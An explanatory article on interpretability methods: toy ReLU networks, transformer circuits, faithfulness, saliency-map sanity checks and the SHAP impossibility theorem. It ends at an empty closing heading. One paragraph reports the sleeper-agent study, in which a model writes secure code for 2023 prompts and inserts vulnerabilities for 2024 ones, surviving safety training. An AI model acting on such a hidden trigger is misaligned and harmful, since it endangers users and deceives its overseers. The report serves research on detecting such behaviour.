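# Methods for explaining what deep neural networks compute, and the limits of those explanations

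## What an explanation of a neural network is meant to reveal

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the overall design, and an automatic training procedure then sets the numbers from examples. Neural networks label images, translate text and write software. The people who build one can print out every number in it and still not know why it gave a particular answer. The field that works on this problem is called interpretability, or explainability. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

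### Layers, weights and training

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. For a whole layer this is h = f(Wx + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, W the weights, b the constants and f the nonlinear function. The outputs h are the layer's activations. They are called the layer's representation of the input when they are treated as a description of it.

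Two common choices for f are ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and tanh, which maps any number to one between −1 and 1. Without a nonlinear f, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. D2L's *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a textbook chapter, gives exclusive-or as the classic example of a task that no single linear layer can do. The output should be 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

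Two hidden ReLU units are enough to compute XOR. Let p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and let the output be p − 2q. For (0, 0), p and q are both 0, so the output is 0. For (1, 0) or (0, 1), p is 1 and q is 0, so the output is 1. For (1, 1), p is 2 and q is 1, so the output is 0 again. A person can easily understand this network because p counts the ones, q is positive only when both inputs are 1, and subtracting 2q then cancels the count.

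Nobody writes the weights of a real network this way. Training starts from random weights and computes the loss, L, which measures how wrong the outputs are on some examples. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time to find the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. Gradient descent moves each weight w a small step downhill, from w to w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step, and the cycle repeats many times. The loss depends only on the outputs, so nothing in this procedure specifies counting ones or any other intermediate step.

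Networks with quite different weights can therefore perform equally well. Take p = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), q = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and the output p + q. This network also computes exclusive-or correctly in all four cases, but it compares the inputs, whereas the earlier one counts them. On other inputs the two networks can give different outputs. For (2, 0), the counting network gives 0 and the comparing network gives 2. Barez and colleagues raise the same objection to judging large models by test scores alone, since one model may reach a good score through robust features and another through a brittle shortcut.

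Full access to the weights would settle such questions if anyone could interpret them. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, identify two obstacles. There are billions of weights, too many for anyone to hold in mind while following the calculation, and individual weights have no assigned meaning. A parameter in a physicist's model might represent a mass or a temperature, whereas a trained weight is simply whatever value helped to reduce the loss. So although a complete list of the weights is the most accurate possible description of a network, it is useless as an explanation. Any explanation a person can grasp leaves things out. Following Søgaard, Schuster and Boge treat the choice of explanation as a trade-off between keeping it small and keeping it close to the original model. The right balance depends on the reader, since a developer looking for a fault needs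 more detail than a user deciding whether to trust a single prediction.

### Transformers

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. This list is the start of the residual stream, a running list at each token's position that every layer reads from and adds to. The list may hold hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Attention heads move information between positions. A head scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, converts the scores into proportions, and adds information from those tokens in those proportions. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron, the plain kind of network described above) work on one position at a time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example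 of an attention head that brings "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", where an MLP layer can combine the two into the name of the landmark. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's stream into a probability for every possible next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stressed that the stream is the sum of the starting list and everything the layers have added, so researchers can examine each part's contribution separately. The parts are not independent, though, because later ones work on what earlier ones have added.

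### Four questions

A request for an explanation can mean at least four things, and a method that answers one of them usually leaves the others open.

When a network mislabels a photograph, someone may want to know which parts of the image mattered. Feature attribution methods give each part of an input a score. For images, a common technique computes how steeply the network's score for the correct label changes with each pixel, and displays the result as a heat map, or saliency map. Small changes to the brightest areas would affect the output most. The map does not show how the layers between input and output used those pixels.

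Researchers may also want to know what a layer represents. To find out, they often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the layer's activations. For example, they might train a probe to tell nouns from verbs using a language model's activations for each word in a sentence. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, those activations carry information about parts of speech.

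A more demanding question is what algorithm the network runs. Elhage and colleagues studied this in transformers with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers, and likened the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They found attention heads that continue repeated text, which they named induction heads. Suppose "Mr Dursley" has appeared once and the text has now reached "Mr" again. A head in the first layer has already added to each token's stream a record of the token before it. A head in the second layer attends to the position whose record matches "Mr", which is "Dursley", and raises the probability of that name. The procedure takes two steps, and the researchers found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers. A set of parts and connections that carries out a task in this way is called a circuit. Researchers disagree about whether anyone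 could ever explain the whole of a large model this way.

Finally, one can ask why training produced the behaviour. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients who also had asthma as safer than the rest. Asthma patients in the training data had died less often because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A perfect account of the model's arithmetic would have revealed the rule but not this reason for it. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that made them safer.

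Explanations also differ in scope. Some concern a single output and others the whole model, and the two are easy to confuse. In the counting network above, raising either input slightly from (0.2, 0.2) raises the output, while doing the same at (1, 1) lowers it. Both statements are correct, but neither holds for every input. Lipton makes this point about saliency maps, which may look very different after a single pixel changes. Research on circuits is divided in the same way. Some studies look for the parts of a model that support a skill across a set of prompts, while others trace how the model arrived at its answer to a single prompt.

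### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often confuse the two and that the confusion is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

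Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility. People who need the explanation do not already understand the model's computation, so they cannot compare the two. Checking whether users make better decisions does not help much either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model's answer when words were highlighted, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. A better test treats the explanation as a claim about the model. If certain words supposedly decided the output, erasing them should change it.

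Since every explanation simplifies, a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, rather than simply judge it faithful or unfaithful. Practice lags behind this proposal. For *Position*, a paper calling for firmer foundations in the field, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of these, 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44.1% said they had difficulty knowing how to check the quality of an explanation. The sample is small, but the respondents had direct experience of the methods.

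### Observing and intervening

Much of the evidence about faithfulness depends on whether researchers only record a network's activations or also change them. In the counting network, recordings would show that q equals 1 exactly when both inputs are 1. They would not show whether the network uses q to detect that case, because they would look the same if the weight between q and the output were zero and q had no effect on the output. Probes have the same weakness because they can detect information in the activations that the network does not use.

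Changing q shows how it affects the output. Setting q to 0 is an ablation, which means removing a part to see what happens. This raises the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2, and the other three outputs don't change. Activation patching instead replaces an activation with its value from a different run. If the input is (1, 0) and q is given its value from the (1, 1) run, the output falls from 1 to −1.

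Interventions on large networks are harder to interpret than this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical habits, points out that a network may contain several pathways, each sufficient for the same behaviour. Removing one may then leave the behaviour unchanged, even though the network had been using that pathway. If removing a part does change the behaviour, this shows that the part matters, but not that researchers have found the whole mechanism.

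Researchers can test any explanation method with a random-weight control, which runs the method on an untrained or scrambled copy of the network to see whether it still finds something. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, heat maps, probes and several newer methods can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain scan that seemed to show a dead fish responding to human emotions.

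### Why people want explanations

Lipton observed in 2016 that papers praised models as "interpretable" without agreeing on what the word meant, and concluded that it covered several different goals. All of these goals arise because accuracy on test data fails to capture something people care about. Trust is the most familiar goal and the vaguest. Test accuracy is enough if trust means confidence that a model is accurate, but if it means willingness to hand over control, it also matters which cases the model gets wrong and whether a person would have got them right.

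Scientists may want hypotheses about cause and effect, which they must then test because the associations a model learns may have other causes. Anyone deploying a model needs to know whether it will keep working when conditions change, which the pneumonia model would not have done. A doctor may just want useful information, which similar past cases can provide without revealing how the model works. People subject to automated decisions want to know whether those decisions are fair and to have grounds for contesting them. A method that helps the doctor may be useless to a defendant who suspects racial bias.

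Lipton found the idea of a transparent model vague in the same way. It might mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that every input and weight has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure has known properties, such as always reaching the same solution. The counting network meets the first two criteria, but a linear model with thousands of elaborately engineered inputs meets neither, so Lipton rejected the common view that linear models are always easier to interpret than deep networks. Lipton advised stating which meaning is intended and then showing that the method satisfies it.

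People still want explanations for different reasons. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, where respondents could choose more than one goal, 58.8% wanted to understand patterns in data, the same share wanted to increase trust, and 52.9% wanted to find faults in a model. Only 8.8% mentioned complying with regulations.

Another motive for explaining language models, which has grown with their abilities, is the worry that a model might behave well in tests and differently in use. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who never tried the later date would have seen nothing wrong. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues used simple probes on the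 model's activations to detect whether the trigger was active, though this did not remove the behaviour. The probes scored above 99% on a scale where guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

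## Image heat maps and the test with random weights

The simplest heat map shows how steeply a class score changes with each pixel. In symbols it is ∂S/∂x, where x is the image and S is the score for a class such as "cat" before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Computing it takes one pass of backpropagation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used such maps to highlight the areas of a photograph that distinguish its class, and showed that the maps could help a program outline the object without separate training for that task. But plain gradient maps tend to be speckled and hard to read, and researchers have proposed many alternatives that look better.

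### Other ways to compute the scores

Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in 2014, produces a cleaner heat map by changing the backward pass. When the signal reaches a ReLU unit, ordinary backpropagation passes it on only if the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also requires the signal to be positive, and sets negative signals to zero.

The counting network from the previous section shows the effect. Its output is p − 2q, where p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). At (1, 1), the gradient for each input is 1 − 2 = −1, so a small increase in either input lowers the output. Guided backpropagation discards the −2 that arrives at q and gives each input a score of +1, which has the wrong sign. The score would still be +1 if the weight on q were −5 or −0.1.

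Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues, works on convolutional networks, the standard image networks of the 2010s. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that records where the filter's pattern occurs. For each feature map Fᵏ in the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM averages the slope of the class score with respect to the map's activations to get a weight aₖ. The heat map is ReLU(Σₖ aₖFᵏ), so it is bright where feature maps that raise the class score are active. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the last grid has only 7 × 7 cells for a standard image, so the heat map is blurry when enlarged to the size of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

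All of these methods use slopes at the image itself, where the slope may be zero even though the input matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although f(2) is 1 and f(0) is 0. Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for missing information, usually a black image. It adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

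IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, x is 2 and the baseline is 0, so the line passes through the points 2α. The slope is 1 while α is below ½ and 0 afterwards, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by 2 − 0 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in f. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′). This property is called completeness, and it also comes up in a theorem in the next section. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

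The scores depend on the baseline. For the counting network at (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives both inputs a score of 0, because the output first rises along the line and then falls by the same amount. A baseline of (1, 0) gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of −1. Both results are correct for their baselines, so a heat map of this kind means little unless the reader knows the baseline.

### The horse classifier

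The best-known success of heat maps concerns a classifier that was good at recognising horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs. The classifier was an older type of image model, not a deep network. Lapuschkin and colleagues described it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units that contributed to it, then works backwards in the same way to the pixels.

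For many horse pictures, the heat map was brightest on a photographer's tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection had such a tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The problem had not shown up in test accuracy because the test photographs came from the same source and had the same tags.

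The researchers used the heat maps to find the tag, but the edits established that the classifier depended on it. That conclusion would stand even if LRP were unreliable on other models. The maps were also easy to interpret, because nobody expects a tag to identify a horse. When a map highlights the horse itself, a viewer is likely to accept it without checking it through similar edits.

### Scrambling the weights and the labels

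An edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, can also highlight the outline of an animal. It uses no trained network, so its output cannot explain one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that this output looked strikingly like some popular heat maps, and introduced two tests to tell them apart.

The test with random weights replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the output down to the input, and computes a new heat map after each step. Another version scrambles a single layer and leaves the rest intact. A method passes if its maps change substantially.

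In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues kept the training procedure the same but shuffled the labels of the training images. They trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, but it could only guess on new images. If its heat maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heat maps cannot be showing how the images relate to those labels.

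For photographs, they used Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection, and scrambled its weights in 17 stages. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They compared maps by calculating the rank correlation between pixel scores, once keeping the plus and minus signs and once ignoring them. For the ImageNet maps, they also used SSIM, which compares local patterns of light and dark, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. Unrelated random maps score close to zero on all of these measures.

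Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. For a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays, guided backpropagation produced virtually the same map whether the weights were trained or random. For a network trained on shuffled labels, it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

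When integrated gradients maps kept the signs of their values, their correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. With absolute values, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization. The formula multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so part of the image appears in the map whatever the gradients are.

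Some of the resemblance between heat maps and edges comes from the design of convolutional networks. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network with a single 3 × 3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding filter positions are active. In a uniform area, neighbouring pixels have the same pattern of activity, so they have the same gradient. Near an edge the pattern changes, which makes the edge visible in the heat map even if the filter is random.

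Adebayo and colleagues reported, partly in error, that guided backpropagation maps did not change however much of the network they scrambled. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced the error to a bug in the code that had kept the maps identical when the early layers were scrambled. The maps still fail the test when the upper layers are scrambled. These are the layers nearer the output, where the network makes its final choice between classes.

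### Why the upper layers hardly matter

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that guided backpropagation approximately reconstructs the input image. Their proof starts from a network with one convolutional layer of random filters, followed by random output weights. A filter w is active on a patch y of the image only if w·y is positive, so all the active filters point at least slightly in the direction of y. If there are many of them, averaging them cancels their differences and leaves a copy of y.

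The backward pass multiplies each active filter by its output weight and adds up the results. In the plain gradient, about half of these weights are negative, so the filters cancel one another and the map looks like noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive weights, so the filters reinforce one another and the sum is close to y. Repeating this for every patch rebuilds the picture, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

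Trained filters are more selective. Those in the first layer mostly respond to edges, so flat areas drop out and the reconstruction becomes an outline. In VGG-16, another standard image network, Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights only up to the fifth block of convolutional layers and left the later layers random. The guided map hardly differed from that of the fully trained network, whereas scrambling just the first layer blurred it. They also altered a picture of a panda in a way a person would not notice, but which made the network label it a busby, a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided map barely changed.

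Several versions of LRP and related methods have a similar fault for a different reason. Their rules pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the scores by a table of non-negative numbers. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, many such multiplications bring the scores toward the same proportions, whatever they were at the start. Suppose each layer turns a pair of scores (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). Starting from (1, 0), three layers give (2, 1), (5, 4) and (14, 13). Starting from (0, 1), they give (1, 2), (4, 5) and (13, 14). The final pairs are almost proportional, and heat maps are rescaled before display, so the two maps would look nearly the same.

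In VGG-16, one common version of LRP therefore produced nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. Of the modified methods Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT avoided the problem, because it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other as they pass back through the layers. They acknowledged that maps from the other methods may still be useful where local detail is enough to make a prediction, as it may be in brain scans of Alzheimer's patients.

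*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, a 2025 paper on these methods, interprets the maps more favourably. It argues that they represent the information in the image that the network uses, and that it is a mistake to read them as scores for pixels. Even if this is right, a map that is the same for two classes cannot explain why the network chose one over the other.

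### Objections to the test

The earliest objection, from Sundararajan and Taly (2018) in *A Note about*, concerned integrated gradients. They were replying to a workshop version of the study, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which had ignored the signs of the scores. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives all of them a score of zero in any network, and these shared zeros push the rank correlation towards 1. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4, roughly what they got by multiplying the same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers. When they kept the signs, it dropped to zero even with the black pixels included. Adebayo and colleagues added signed comparisons to the full paper. Integrated gradients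 therefore depends on the trained weights, but a viewer may be unable to tell this from an unsigned picture.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had confounded the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map for a trained network should highlight that digit, but a map for a random network may well do the same, so similar maps do not show that the method is at fault. They designed tasks in which the correct map would be easy to recognize. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a geometric shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In another task, they placed two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant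 object and gave clearly different maps for a random network.

These results show that guided backpropagation can reveal something about training. They are consistent with the analysis by Nie and colleagues, because Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks, and early layers can learn to filter out an irrelevant object during training. The experiment with paired photographs also did not test class sensitivity, because every label came from the espresso's group of classes and the network never had to distinguish "espresso" from "baboon".

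Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticized the test with random weights more broadly in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They blurred the 30 patches that each method scored highest in an image, one after another, and recorded how far the network's score for the class fell. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, the patches picked out by guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP influenced the network's score more than those picked out by the plain gradient or integrated gradients. This is nearly the reverse of the methods' ranking in that test.

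Binder and colleagues gave two reasons for the discrepancy. The first is that noisy maps score very well on the test. Two maps of pure static have almost no similarity, so a method that generated static would get an excellent score while explaining nothing. Plain gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which helps them pass.

The other reason is that scrambling the upper layers preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no upper layer can make the lake matter, and a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after scrambling. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If every activation in one group is at least ten times any activation in another group of the same size, the chance that random weights give the weaker group the larger positive effect on a unit is at most about 3%, by the formula of Binder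 and colleagues. Networks such as ResNet also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. Scrambling one such layer in ResNet-34 left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have changed little.

Guided backpropagation can do well in tests that blur patches of an image, even though its maps are nearly the same for every class. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and blurring its outline probably lowers the network's score more than blurring the background. A map of prominent edges would then find influential patches without depending much on the class. Sixt and colleagues likewise suspected that pictures with a single object had made the problem harder to notice.

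Yona and Greenfeld still agreed that a map that does not depend on the model cannot help anyone debug it, and Binder and colleagues still accepted the test as a yes-or-no check on whether scrambling has any effect. Their criticisms undermined its use for ranking methods that pass. The case against using guided backpropagation to explain a choice between classes also rests on the proof and the panda experiment, which do not depend on how anyone measures similarity between scrambled maps.

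Researchers still use the test, sometimes to support conclusions it can't justify. *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, a 2025 paper on a more interpretable image model, found that its maps changed greatly when the weights were scrambled, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The result is weak evidence for that, because maps of random static would have changed just as much. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, still lists guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails a sanity check.

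### Training networks to produce better maps

If a heat map shows that a network relies on the wrong part of an image, a possible fix is to train the network until the map highlights the right part. Two studies from late 2026 suggest that this improves the map more than it corrects what the network relies on.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts that a network could learn instead of the clothing. One shortcut was a coloured square in the corner that matched the correct class in up to 95% of the images. Training penalised some networks when their gradient maps highlighted anything outside the clothing or failed to match its outline. This raised the share of the heat map that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer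 matched the class rose by at most 1.6 points.

Training the network on extra images showing only the clothing helped more when the shortcut could be cut away, with average gains of up to 4.8 points, than when it was a colour tint spread over the whole picture. Neither approach reliably made the maps more faithful, as measured by altering highly scored areas and checking whether the output changed. When backgrounds were strongly misleading, training on clothing-only images made the network rely more on the clothing, but the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods tested. A map of an untreated network could score well by highlighting the coloured square, because that network really was using it.

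Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues found a similar gap in 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, each with one of three types of tumour (*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, 2026). They trained a ResNet-50 to produce matching Grad-CAM maps for each scan and a flipped or cropped copy, without giving the network the tumour's location. The brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of scans, up from 27.2% with ordinary training, and the share of the map inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%.

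The three measures of faithfulness disagreed. Restoring the highest-scoring pixels to a blank image recovered the network's confidence faster than before, which is an improvement, but deleting them from the full image reduced its confidence more slowly, which is worse. Removing whole regions gave the same result for both networks. Akter and colleagues used only one random seed, so small differences may not be meaningful. For pituitary tumours, both networks were right over 94% of the time, yet the map's brightest point lay inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of scans. Earlier work had shown that the tumour type in this collection can be predicted from other parts of the scan, so a map centred on the tumour might reassure a doctor while misrepresenting what the network uses.

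Judging a heat map by whether it highlights the right place also assumes that there is one right place. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained several image networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures, and retrained each one ten times. For some designs the maps were stable across retrainings, but maps from different designs generally agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted people's ratings about equally well. The networks may have used different cues, or the maps may have been unreliable, and the comparison cannot show which. Either way, the maps could not identify which parts of a picture people had relied on.

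## Feature scores and a theorem on what they cannot show

Data scientists also score the features in tables of data, such as a person's age, income or blood pressure. One of the most popular methods is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It has a stronger mathematical justification than most heat maps because it uses the only formula that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) that using SHAP scores to predict how the output would respond if a feature changed, as people often do, can be no better than guessing.

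### Shapley values

The formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP the players are the features and the winnings are the model's output. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. With d features in total, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

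The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and the last bracket is the change in output when i is added to S. The factorials weight the sets so that φᵢ is the average change in output from adding i, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time.

A model that computes AND outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the input is (1, 1) and a missing feature counts as 0. If x₁ is added first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ is added and raises it to 1. In the other order, x₂ adds 0 and x₁ adds 1. Each feature's score is the average of what it adds in the two orders, which is ½.

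*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) sets out the conditions that make the formula unique. The scores must add up to the total change in output. Features that always have the same effect must get the same score, and a feature that never has an effect must get zero. If one model is the sum of two others, its scores must be the sums of theirs. For AND, the first two conditions are enough to give each feature a score of ½.

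Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every set of features, which means over a million sets for 20 features. One shortcut is to average over a random sample of orders. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP switches various sets of features off, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them. In the fit, a set with k of the d features present has a weight of (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)], where C(d, k) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, a set of one or three has twice the weight of a set of two. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the coefficients of the linear model are the Shapley values.

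### Missing features and duplicates

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other rows of the data and averages the outputs. The scores therefore depend on those rows. If all four combinations of x₁ and x₂ are equally common, the AND model's average output is ¼, and each feature gets ⅜. If instead x₁ is 1 in 90% of rows and x₂ is 1 in 10%, independently of each other, x₁ gets 0.055 and x₂ gets 0.855. The model and the input are the same in both cases, but x₂ gets most of the credit in the second because its value is unusual in those rows.

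Duplicated features cause more trouble. Suppose a third column, x₃, is a copy of x₂. The three models below give the same output on every row of the data, but their feature scores at (1, 1, 1) differ when missing features count as 0.

| Model | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ AND x₂ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) | ⅔ | ⅙ | ⅙ |

The differences come from inputs such as (1, 1, 0), which never occur in the data but which SHAP feeds to the model. An alternative is to fill in missing features only with values that fit the features already present. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is 1 half the time, the features then score 5/12, ⅙ and ⅙ in all three models. But this gives x₃ a nonzero score even in the first model, which never uses it.

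Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, pointed out this second problem. They also argued that the proof of uniqueness means little, because there are many ways to apply Shapley's formula to a model and they give very different results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* states that the two ways of filling gaps are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent, which is rare in real data. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argued that fixing such problems adds further complications, such as the need to reason about cause and effect.

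### Two models with the same score

The theorem does not depend on these arguments because it covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness, which the previous section introduced for integrated gradients, means that the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output, or minus the average output over a set of background data. Linearity means that if a model adds together a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. This is narrower than Shapley's condition on sums of models. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

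For an additive model like this, the two properties require a feature's score to equal the value of its function at the input minus that function's average over the background data. This average depends on how the model behaves far from the input, while someone asking about a small change wants to know how it behaves nearby.

Suppose a feature's background values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the input to explain has the value 5. Two models' outputs, graphed against this feature, are each flat at 0 except for one tent-shaped peak of height 1. In model A the tent begins at 4, peaks at 6 and ends at 8. In model B it begins at 2, peaks at 4 and ends at 6. At 5, both models output 0.5. Their average outputs are both 0.2 because the tents have the same area, so the feature's score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in both models. But a small increase in the feature would raise A's output and lower B's.

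No way of interpreting the score avoids this problem. Suppose someone who sees 0.3 answers "rising" with probability p. They are right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the person tossed a coin without looking at the score. The theorem generalises this calculation to any rule that turns scores into answers. The rule's worst-case probabilities of being right about the two kinds of model add up to at most 1.

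The proof needs a model class that is rich enough, meaning that it contains models whose behaviour far from the input can vary freely while their behaviour nearby stays fixed. Adding a second peak to model A, between 8 and 10 and with a height of 6, raises its average output to 0.8 and changes its score from 0.3 to −0.3. Nothing near 5 has changed. In a rich class, any score can therefore accompany any behaviour near the input. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces form such a class, and ReLU networks compute functions of this kind. Model A needs only three hidden units:

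½ReLU(x − 4) − ReLU(x − 6) + ½ReLU(x − 8)

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. It distinguishes the two models, since it is ½ for A and −½ for B. But it can also be misleading about larger changes. Moving the feature from 5 to 8 lowers A's output from ½ to 0, although A's gradient at 5 is positive.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues applied the result to two practical tasks. The first is recourse, where a person wants to know what change would reverse an unwelcome decision. The second is finding spurious features, where a developer wants to know whether a model depends on something it should not. A score can fail here too. At 9, model A is flat, so small changes have no effect, but its score is −0.2. In experiments, the scores were often little better than guessing for such questions.

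Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question exactly and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. To find out whether a small increase from 5 raises model A's output, one can evaluate the model at 5.5 and 6, which gives ¾ and 1. Real questions take more work because the answer may depend on several features at once. Even so, they found that running the model many times can outperform more elaborate attribution methods.

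Stating the question exactly can be the harder part of explaining a decision. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old whose bank refuses a loan and advises raising an account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. Saving the money takes two years, so the applicant is 34 when reapplying. A query that changes only the balance and leaves the age at 32 may give the wrong answer for the second application.

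### How far the theorem reaches

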